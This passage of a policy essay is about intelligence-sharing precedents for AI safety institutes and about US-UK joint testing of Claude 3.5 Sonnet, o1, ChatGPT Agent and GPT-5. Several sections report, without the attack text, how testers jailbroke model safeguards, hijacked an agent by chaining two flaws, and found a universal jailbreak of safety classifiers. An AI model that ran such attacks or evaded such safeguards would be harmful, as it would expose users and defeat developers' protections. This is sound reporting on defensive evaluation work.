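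Their nuclear case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and the agency became more willing to accept intelligence from member states. In 1992, its measurements in North Korea did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. The United States supplied satellite photographs of sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The agency showed them to its governing board in a closed session in February 1993, and the board demanded access to two sites. North Korea refused, complained that the agency was relying on a hostile country's intelligence, and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

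Institutes hold comparable secrets, such as full transcripts of attacks, test questions about pathogens and information that developers gave them in confidence. If Carnegie and Carson are right, a circle would have fewer readers, but they would see more. With the invented numbers, if the ten institutes' chances of finding an error were independent, an institute would have to share only about a tenth more results in confidence than it would publish for readers to find as many errors. If half the errors lay in a shared tool that outsiders would question, it would have to share nearly twice as many results as it would publish.

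The analogy is imperfect. The United States had strong reasons to want North Korea caught, and secrecy removed the one obstacle to helping. An institute that finds a serious flaw in a model from its own country may want to keep quiet even if a promise of confidentiality protects its sources and methods, because allied governments are customers for that model and might stop buying it if they learned of the flaw.

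A government that shares information decides what to share, and the recipients can't easily tell what is missing. This also makes the theory hard to test, because researchers can rarely see what a government would have disclosed under different rules.

The recipient's freedom to use the information also matters. In early 2003 the United States gave the same agency documents about a supposed Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. After consulting outside experts, the agency concluded that the documents were not authentic, and its director said so publicly at the United Nations Security Council on 7 March. A small group of readers had found the error, as the second premise implies. But the agency was able to consult outsiders and announce what it found. An AI institute that needs an ally's consent before passing anything on might not be able to do either. The correction did not stop the invasion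 of Iraq, which began less than two weeks later.

### The US centre's halt in publishing

Accountability to the public is the only benefit of openness that a restricted circle cannot supply at all. In 2026, the United States ran something close to an experiment in doing without that accountability.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Within days, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed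 for testing to give more weight to security, and some officials saw the halt as an attempt to take control of testing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her statement gave no reason for the halt.

The centre kept testing models and still published some results. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, followed six days later. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. UK AISI had meanwhile published its scores for Claude Mythos Preview, an American model, so Americans could get a government's measurements of it from the UK.

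Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August and asked for the specific justification for blocking them. His main, narrower complaint was that the centre's latest evaluations reportedly omitted findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, although the administration's own AI plan had directed the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna also quoted the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyber attacks, and asked what the department meant to do about it. He could ask this because the two institutes had published their assessment, and legislators have no such starting point when an assessment is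 withheld.

Officials have made the case for secrecy more fully for weapons than for AI. In August 2026 members of Congress protested that the Pentagon's weapons-testing office had removed its public reports from its website. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed picture of American weaknesses from such material, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A series of reports on AI models could help adversaries in the same way, even if each report were harmless alone. That argument is much stronger for a transcript of an attack than for a score, and it doesn't justify keeping findings about propaganda in Chinese models secret. Critics suspected the Pentagon of wanting to escape scrutiny, since it had already cut the testing office's staff by about 74 per cent.

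Some argue that closer White House control could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The argument has weight because officials have been free to ignore the centre's test results. Critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

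An allied institute could give some protection against altered findings. If British testers had worked on the same model, they would notice that the American conclusions had changed, but they might not be able to tell anyone outside the two governments.

The US government also withheld results before Cairncross. According to The Decoder, NIST never published the results of the 2024 exercise in Virginia, reportedly to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and a former staff member told reporters that releasing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. Governments that test models will often find the results awkward, whichever party is in power.

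Legislators who can read secret material can hold officials to account even if it isn't published. Five Democratic senators proposed something like this on 3 August, when they asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on restricting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. By then the White House had finished its framework for testing models but had not said what was in it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Cairncross's office later declined to give key documents on the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

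The Commerce Department has a poor record of answering such letters. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She and Khanna wrote as members of the minority, who cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January, the chairs will be able to demand the centre's unpublished assessments.

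## Control by the originator: how the Five Eyes share secrets

Governments that exchange secrets usually observe originator control, the rule that whoever produced a piece of information decides who else may receive it. This leads to the third-party rule, under which a government doesn't pass information from one partner to anyone else without that partner's consent. A committee chair in Washington will therefore find it easier to get the US centre's own assessments than anything the centre received from London. Some governments count their own oversight bodies as third parties, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

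The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, now known as the Five Eyes, have exchanged intelligence under such rules for decades. Few restricted sharing groups have lasted as long, so the alliance is a good test of whether members keep sharing when their interests diverge.

### The agreement of 1946

Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement, now known as UKUSA, on 5 March 1946 and added detailed appendices over the next ten years, according to the US National Security Agency's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. The agreement covers signals intelligence, which agencies get by intercepting other countries' communications. Both governments kept the text secret until 2010. Each side promised to give the other its signals intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, so a partner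 could receive a report without already knowing it existed.

The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) is a draft the two sides approved four months before they signed the final agreement. It lists six things to exchange: intercepted messages, documents and equipment acquired from foreign communications services, analysis of who was sending messages to whom, code-breaking, decrypted and translated texts, and information about how other countries organised their communications. Either side could exclude a piece of work from the exchange only if the other agreed, and the signed agreement kept that rule.

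The draft treated methods and techniques more cautiously. Either side could decide on its own to withhold a method if its "special interests" required this, but it had to notify the other and describe the method well enough to convey its significance. The recipient would then know that something was missing, which recipients of confidential information usually don't. An institute bound by such a clause could withhold a jailbreak from its partners, but it would have to tell them that it had one and roughly how serious it was. The safeguard is weak because the party withholding the method judged whether its own description was good enough.

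The 1946 UKUSA agreement defined third parties as all individuals and authorities outside the United States, the British Empire and the Dominions. Neither the United States nor Britain could tell a third party that the agreement existed. Each needed the other's consent to work with a third party on signals intelligence, and then had to share the results with the other. The Dominions, self-governing countries that included Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were neither parties nor third parties. They could take part if they accepted the same security terms, and the Americans had to approach all of them except Canada through London. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*. The arrangement remained a set of two-way agreements until 1993, when members could begin exchanging information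 as a group, according to *NSA's foreign partnerships* (2014).

Two other clauses in the draft matter for AI. Each government needed the other's consent before giving the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, and either could end the agreement at any time by giving notice. Lawfare's *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* reports that President Truman had given his officials similar freedom in 1945, when he authorised them to "extend, modify or discontinue" the collaboration in the best interests of the United States. Since nothing in the draft would have forced the members to stay, the alliance has lasted because they kept choosing it.

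The generous default for sharing applied only to signals intelligence. The agencies exchanged related material if it had a technical use and did not harm national interests. The *U.K.-U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement* (1955) kept this condition.

### From the producer to a partner's desk

The two governments' 1961 General Security Agreement, which Privacy International obtained through a lawsuit, set rules for all the classified information they exchanged. A government that receives information under the agreement promises not to release it to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as the sender does, to use it only for the purpose given, and to respect private rights such as patents and trade secrets.

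Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss an AI model they have stolen. The analyst who writes the report first decides how secret it is. She then adds a releasability marking, which lists the countries that may see it. NOFORN means that no foreigner may see the report, while "REL TO USA, FVEY" allows all five allies to see it. A shorter list might include only Britain besides the United States. Another marking, ORCON, requires even other American agencies to ask the NSA before they pass the report on. The analyst may also write a second version that leaves out how the NSA intercepted the messages, so that more people can read it.

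The report then goes over a secure network to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Under appendices from the 1940s that the NSA has released, each side would keep liaison staff at the other's agencies, and both would standardise terms, layout and procedure as far as possible. Both sides based their handling rules on the same text, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946). GCHQ gives the report a British classification that protects it at least as well as the American one, and sends it to officials who have a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is a government's judgment, after checking someone's background, that it can trust them with secrets. Someone has a need to know if their work requires this particular report.

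If one of those officials wants to warn the German government, she has to ask GCHQ, which asks the NSA. The NSA may agree, refuse, or supply a less detailed version. She would have the same difficulty warning a company whose staff have no clearances.

These rules protect sources, but they can obstruct people the sender trusts. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) urged American agencies to drop the NOFORN marking for officers from the other four countries who work inside those agencies. The marking may prevent a British officer on secondment from reading what the American at the next desk is working on.

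Control over further use can protect people as well as sources. Privacy International gives the example of Maher Arar. Inaccurate Canadian intelligence about him reached the United States, and American officials detained him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. But an oversight body can hardly investigate independently if it needs a foreign agency's consent to see what that agency supplied, and Privacy International expects foreign agencies to refuse. It suggests an exception that would let oversight bodies in both countries read shared information. Without one, the new committee chairs in Washington could have difficulty if they wanted to compare the US centre's findings with Britain's.

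### Atomic research and defence science

Intelligence officers mostly exchange reports, but scientists at AI institutes also need to compare experiments. Sharing atomic research is a closer precedent, and it began badly for Britain.

British scientists had worked on the American atomic bomb during the war, and Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to keep cooperating. Few members of Congress knew of this. On 1 August 1946, less than five months after the signals agreement, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act made it a crime to give other countries, including Britain, most information about making atomic weapons and the material for them.

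Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it in October 1952. The Act probably slowed the British down, and it made them repeat work that Americans had already done. The case is poor evidence of how long secrecy can delay an outsider, because British scientists had learned a great deal at American laboratories before 1946. It does show that a vote in the larger country's legislature can undo a secret promise between two leaders.

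The two governments shared other defence research more freely, though with some interruption. Documents published by the U.S. State Department show that around 1950 they agreed on a "full and frank interchange" of classified military information outside a few declared fields. Either could withdraw another field from the exchange by notifying the other. The agreement also provided that information on guided missiles should begin to flow again "at once", so one or both governments must have stopped it.

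Atomic cooperation returned in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested hydrogen bombs. Congress changed the law to allow exchange with allies that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. Under it, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories meet in joint working groups, each on one subject, and compare their methods and results in detail. Neither government may pass on what it receives without the other's permission.

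AI institutes could copy the working groups. For example, a dozen cleared specialists in biological risks could read one another's test questions and transcripts without sharing them with every official in an allied government. The condition Congress set is less encouraging for small institutes. Britain regained access after it showed it could do much of the work alone, but an institute with few testers and no unusual expertise has little to offer in return.

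The five countries also share defence science outside the nuclear field. The Technical Cooperation Program grew out of an agreement between Eisenhower and Macmillan in October 1957 to pool their countries' scientific efforts. The United States, Britain and Canada were its first members, and Australia joined in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969. Government scientists meet in groups organised by subject, share what they are researching so that they can divide the work, and sometimes run trials together. Each country chooses which projects to join. The program is the closest precedent for cooperation among AI institutes, because the members are the same five countries and most of the work is ordinary research. But the governments generally own or pay for the research they bring to the program, whereas an AI institute has to borrow the model it studies.

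### Why governments share, and how the strongest polices the rest

Governments share intelligence because it is cheaper than collecting everything themselves, and they gain more if each specialises. *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (Walsh, 2007) asked why they trust one another enough to do it. A sender can cheat by inventing intelligence, withholding it or exaggerating how good its sources are. A recipient can cheat by passing intelligence to others, and may also leak it unintentionally if a spy works in one of its offices. Specialisation makes the partners more vulnerable because each has given up the means of checking or replacing what the others supply.

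In trade or arms control, a government can often deter cheating by publicly accusing the cheat. Intelligence agencies can rarely do this without revealing the secrets they wanted to protect, and they can't easily inspect a partner that hides its sources. Walsh argues that governments often solve the problem with hierarchy. One state interprets the agreement, monitors the others and punishes those that cheat, and the others accept this in return for intelligence, money or protection. Hierarchy burdens both sides, so he expects it when cooperation is valuable, cheating would be very harmful and supervision is manageable.

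His clearest case is West Germany after the war. The Americans wanted the reports of the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers who knew the Soviet military well. But they feared that former Nazis on its staff could be blackmailed and that Soviet agents had penetrated it. So the CIA paid much of the organisation's budget, attached its own officers to every department, received all its reports and insisted on learning the names of its staff.

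The Americans supervised Britain much more lightly, because the two countries wanted similar things in Europe and their agencies' abilities overlapped. Walsh still finds a hierarchy in the relationship. The United States paid a much larger share of the cost of joint facilities and stationed many of its own people at British sites, which gave it direct access to most of the raw signals intelligence. Britain gained more from the exchange, since the American agencies were far larger and richer. The joint facilities also reassured the British by making the Americans partly dependent on Britain.

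Walsh wrote before the UKUSA text became public, so he inferred its contents from a wartime agreement and historians' accounts. The 1945 draft supports him on the common security rules, but nearly all its obligations are mutual, and it gave London control over American dealings with most of the Dominions. If the United States dominated the partnership, it did so through money, staff and equipment rather than the right to interpret the agreement, which Walsh lists first among a dominant state's powers.

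Weaker partners also have to decide whether to trust the strong one. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of Walsh's later book, Webb admitted to usually thinking about how reliable Washington's partners were. The WikiLeaks disclosures of American military and diplomatic documents had raised the opposite question of whether those partners might distrust the United States and share less.

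### When sharing stops

In 1985 New Zealand's government, under David Lange, refused a visit by an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the military intelligence it gave New Zealand, and in 1986 it suspended its treaty obligation to defend the country. But New Zealand's signals intelligence agency stayed in the Five Eyes and opened an interception station at Waihopai in 1989.

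Lange later wrote that he had not known how far his country was committed to an international electronic network. Lawfare quotes him as calling it "an outrage that I and other ministers were told so little". The agencies' cooperation survived a serious quarrel between their governments, perhaps partly because the politicians did not know enough to interfere. An AI institute could hardly have the same protection, since newspapers and legislators follow its work and its ministers announce its partnerships.

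Forty years later, Britain reportedly withheld intelligence from the United States. In September 2025, American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that they accused of carrying drugs, and by late November they had killed 83 people in 21 strikes. Britain has territories in the region and had often told the Americans about suspected smugglers. CNN reported that Britain stopped because it believed the strikes broke international law, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) says more cautiously that Britain, Canada and Colombia "may have stopped or adjusted" what they shared about such boats.

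The dispute shows a limit of originator control. Under the 1961 terms, a recipient may use information only for the purpose given, but once Britain had told the Americans where a boat was, it could not take the information back and could only refuse to supply more. An institute that sends an ally a working jailbreak to test the ally's own safeguards relies on the same promise about use, though the ally's intelligence service might see another use for the jailbreak.

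The United States also interrupted sharing with a country outside the alliance when it briefly suspended intelligence support to Ukraine in March 2025. Such a decision can bind other allies, because under the third-party rule Britain would need American consent to give Ukraine any American intelligence it held, even if it disagreed with the suspension.

Trust has declined since then. The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners* quotes a 2025 report in which Danish military intelligence complained that Washington had made American wealth and technology "a tool of power", even with allies. The causes of distrust listed in The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026) include the temporary ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models, the cuts to intelligence for Ukraine, and a war on Iran that Washington began without telling its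 European allies. By June, members of Congress were trying to safeguard cooperation with the Five Eyes and with partners such as Japan, according to Intelligence Online's *US Congress pushes for more Indo-Pacific intelligence sharing* (2026). In September, the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) described a trend among allies towards greater autonomy.

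The five members have still kept the arrangement going through quarrels that might have ended an ordinary agreement. In the cases that have become public, members stopped sharing on one subject, or with one partner, and carried on with the rest. The true number of interruptions is surely higher, because outsiders would not hear of most of them. The alliance has lasted partly because its members exchange so much that a government can protest about drug boats and still want the intelligence on Russia. AI institutes don't have this variety, so if two of them share results only about the most advanced models, a suspension on that subject ends the whole exchange.

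### Using intelligence channels for AI results

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that dates from May 2024. UK AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute will hold regular exchanges on models' abilities, emerging risks and test methods, and the two governments will work on common standards. The governments will also improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations but did not commit to either.

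This division makes sense for institutes that publish. If every exchange went through intelligence channels, even harmless test methods would become classified, and university researchers without clearances could not work on them. But the Cabinet Office did not define what counts as sensitive, and that is hard to decide. A transcript of a successful network attack would presumably qualify. A score might not, unless it showed that a widely used model was unexpectedly dangerous.

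Receiving a partner's secret results can also restrict what an institute publishes of its own work. If a British scientist reads a secret Canadian finding about a weakness in several models, and finds the same weakness herself a month later, she may have to show that she did not rely on the Canadian work before she can publish. An institute could avoid this by letting only some of its staff read secret reports, but then the people who design its tests might not learn which weaknesses to test for.

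*Foreign Intelligence Liaison* distinguishes between sharing secret assessments and sharing the top secret sources behind them, which are the most valuable and most easily lost. For an AI institute, the assessment might be that a model can take over a small company's network, and the source would be the full transcript. Allies could act on the assessment alone, but they could not check it. Walsh suggests that governments ask for some of the raw information so that they can catch a partner's mistakes or lies. Institutes that want to correct one another would therefore have to share the material that would do the most harm if it leaked.

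Companies fit the intelligence model worst, because UK AISI tests models that developers lend it voluntarily, while an intelligence agency doesn't ask permission from the people whose messages it intercepts. A developer that dislikes how an institute shared a finding can refuse to lend it the next model, which gives the developer something close to a veto even if the institute is formally the originator. The 1961 promise to respect trade secrets would strengthen the developer's position, since an account of how a model's safeguards failed may reveal how they work.

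The developer is also the reader most likely to fix the flaw. A strict version of the old commercial clause would require an ally's consent before an institute warned the company, because the company would profit from a safer product. The 1961 agreement offers a way around this in its annex on industry, which let governments give classified material to cleared companies, including some under the other country's ownership. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent, is the sort of company the drafters had in mind. Companies under a third country's control were normally ineligible for classified contracts, though the government that owned the information could make exceptions. Under those rules, a French or Chinese developer might never learn of a flaw that its models share with American ones.

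The hierarchy that Walsh describes also doesn't fully apply to the AI institutes. The United States polices its intelligence partners with large agencies, but the US centre is much smaller than UK AISI. American power over the exchange comes from the developers and the government's influence on them, as British testers learned in September. Partners can reduce the risk without anyone in charge by following two of Walsh's simpler suggestions: share only where their interests match, and specify in advance what they will share. Britain, Canada and the United States all want to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, but they may disagree about a finding that would lead hospitals in London or Toronto to stop buying an American model.

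Britain and Canada would have to agree beforehand that either institute may warn a model's developer about a dangerous flaw, whichever of them found it. With only a general promise to use "appropriate" channels, the Canadian institute could receive a British finding about an American model and be unable to discuss it with the model's developer until Britain consented.

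## Testing together: the US–UK partnership

Britain and the United States had published two coordinated evaluations by the end of 2024, both of American models that their institutes had tested before release. Britain and Canada have only agreed to explore such evaluations.

In joint testing, two institutes plan the evaluation of a model together and compare methods and results while they can still change the tests. Institutes that only exchange finished reports cooperate less closely. According to Anthropic's own account, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, UK AISI tested a near-final version of that model in mid-2024 and then shared its results with the US centre. The US centre could learn from the results, but it was too late to suggest a better test.

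Two institutes can also test the same model without consulting each other. This gives two independent measurements, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Institutes that test jointly can correct each other's mistakes earlier, but one may also persuade the other to accept its mistakes.

### The memorandum of April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Neither government seems to have published the full text, but the UK government published a one-page summary of its "key elements", *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

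According to the summary, the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities"

The two governments also intended to work with other countries on international standards for safety testing. Two weeks later, Donelan told the House of Commons that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

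The summary uses "intend to" throughout, as governments usually do when they don't want a promise to be legally binding. It sets no deadlines and doesn't mention classified material, which presumably remains under the two countries' 1961 security agreement. It also has no equivalent of the intelligence partners' routine sharing without request, or of the 1945 draft's rule on withheld methods. If UK AISI withheld a finding from the US centre, the published summary wouldn't oblige it to say that the finding existed.

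The institutes agreed to share information in accordance with national laws and regulations "and contracts". A developer's contract with one institute could bar that institute from sharing certain findings with the other, and the memorandum would not override that.

The memorandum also did not give either institute access to any model. The US centre signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST said it would work closely with UK AISI on suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the American testing would build on UK AISI's earlier test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

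In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, according to NIST. This was the closest the US and UK institutes came to the promised test of a publicly accessible model. By then the two were also testing models that the public could not yet use, which the summary had not promised.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The two institutes had tested it beforehand and given Anthropic their initial findings. They published their results on 19 November.

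MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel. That was fair, because each institute ran its own tests, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls "separate but complementary". But in the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that they also worked together to improve their methods and interpret their findings.

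Both institutes first tried their tests on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that had held the model back. They fixed these before running the full tests. In many of the full tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a list of software tools and proposed an action, which a program carried out in a sealed environment. The program returned the result and the model proposed its next action, and this continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

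To test hacking, the US centre used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions in which the player must find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten tries at each challenge, and the centre counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. UK AISI scored its own 47 tasks in the same way. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately. Reviewers rated the skill each task required on a scale from a technical person with no security training, through an apprentice with one to three years' experience, to an expert.

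UK AISI's staff also helped the model with a few tasks it had failed, to find out how much a human would have to contribute. In one of the harder tasks, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the most important one, even with hints.

The US centre tested the model in biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, from a public set called LAB-Bench. The model did much worse than human experts in three of the five categories tested and about as well as them at reading tables. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. These questions concern ordinary research, and the centre did not test knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI also tested the model's biological abilities but did not publish its findings, and the public can't tell whether the Americans saw them.

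Both institutes also bypassed the model's safeguards. The US centre used variants of public jailbreaks, and the model complied with most harmful requests in every category tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had developed against the June version of the model, which still worked well without changes. An institute that had not tested the earlier version would have had to develop an attack from scratch. The published report gives success rates for this and other attacks but refers to them by number, so readers can see how weak the safeguards were without learning how to bypass them.

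The institutes warned readers not to use the results to judge whether the model was safe to release. They had little time and had tuned their agents for Anthropic's models, so the comparisons with OpenAI's models may have been unfair. NIST did not say whether Anthropic changed anything in response to the findings.

### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released its model o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their joint evaluation 13 days later. They tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology and software development, but not its safeguards. UK AISI again kept its biology findings private.

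Other agencies helped the US centre this time. Specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, read transcripts of the hacking tests. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes published detailed results even though an intelligence agency was involved.

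The version of o1 that the US and UK institutes tested often had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. In the second technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that they added ways for it to recover from such errors, and that a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher.

These are the main scores from the two evaluations. Newer models have long since overtaken both systems.

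| Test | Who ran it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US centre | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | US centre | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
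| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. UK AISI had only 14 apprentice-level tasks in the first evaluation, so the upgraded Sonnet's lead of 36 to 29 per cent is a difference of one task. It was one task behind on the American challenges. The same Sonnet scored 46 per cent at apprentice level when the institutes retested it for comparison with o1, on a set reduced to 13 tasks.

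The two institutes got different results when they tested o1's hacking ability. In the American test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, and three more. In the British test, it did somewhat worse than the upgraded Sonnet, though within the margin of error. Someone who saw only one institute's scores might have concluded either that OpenAI had built a model that was much better at hacking or that it had made no progress, depending on which scores they saw.

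All three extra challenges were in cryptography, and NIST concluded that o1 was about as capable as the comparison models except in that area. The conclusion is tentative, since even the American scores had overlapping margins of error, but it is more accurate than what either institute's results alone would have suggested. This is the best example from the two evaluations of something that one institute would probably have missed. But two bodies that tested the model separately and published their scores would have revealed the same pattern without working in private.

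### Whether the institutes caught each other's mistakes

The UK's private tasks helped check for one possible error in the American results. Developers train models on internet text that may include solutions to public challenges, and a model trained on the solutions will look more capable than it is. The US centre could not check for this with Cybench, which is entirely public. UK AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet on both public and private tasks, and the model did slightly worse on the private ones. The institute had too few tasks to be sure of the cause, but it took the results as some evidence that prior exposure to solutions did not explain its main conclusions. This gave the US centre slightly more reason to trust its own scores.

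It is harder to show that either institute corrected the other's work. Both found many faults in the testing, but they did not say whether either had spotted any of the other's. UK AISI repaired a tool that kept timing out, and its staff counted some correct answers by hand because the model had submitted them in the wrong format. In the software tests, it ran some tasks fewer times than planned and may have recorded some technical breakdowns as failures by the model. The US centre fixed bugs in several of the Cybench challenges.

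Both institutes missed at least one mistake in the o1 report. The summary of hacking results gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46 per cent, equal to that of the best comparison model. The detailed results give it as 36 per cent, which is also the figure on NIST's website. Readers can find the inconsistency by comparing the two sections, but only because the institutes published the report.

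The institutes also shared some tools, so some mistakes could have affected both. The US centre adapted its machine-learning test and Cybench to run on UK AISI's Inspect software.

The reports describe each institute running its own tests and never mention the two exchanging tests. The obvious way to check each other's work would have been for the US centre to run UK AISI's 32 private hacking tasks itself.

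### Flaws found in 2025

By 2025 the institutes were spending more time on developers' safeguards and products. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work on 12 September. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US centre found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The centre's staff first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

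From May 2025, UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of the models without some of their safeguards, and to the reasoning of the systems that monitor users' conversations. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its safeguards and let the institute try again. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

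NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described the US centre's evaluations as "completed in partnership with" UK AISI. The two institutes seem to have divided the work on OpenAI. The US centre looked for ways to break into the product and UK AISI looked for ways to misuse it, so together they covered more than either did alone. A single institute with enough staff and the right specialists could have done both.

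Anthropic's case may have been closer to joint testing. The company gave both institutes several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", programs that screen conversations for attempts to get past the model's rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign the safeguards rather than block that one attack. But it credits this and its other examples to "government red-teamers" or to both institutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether one institute found the jailbreak alone or needed the other's help.

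Both companies report that confidential access made the testing more effective. Anthropic showed the testers how its safeguards were built and how the classifiers scored each attempt, details that would be risky to publish. This supports the premise that a restricted result can be very useful even when only a few well-placed people see it. However, the evidence comes from the companies, which could choose which flaws to describe and had already fixed many of those they did.

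In 2024 the institutes published their own scores, including some that were unflattering to the developers. Their September 2025 announcements were only a few paragraphs long and referred readers to the companies' accounts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praised the "value of UK-US partnership on AI security" but did not identify anything that one partner had found in the other's work.

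### The technology agreement and the trade dispute

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a second memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covered AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes.

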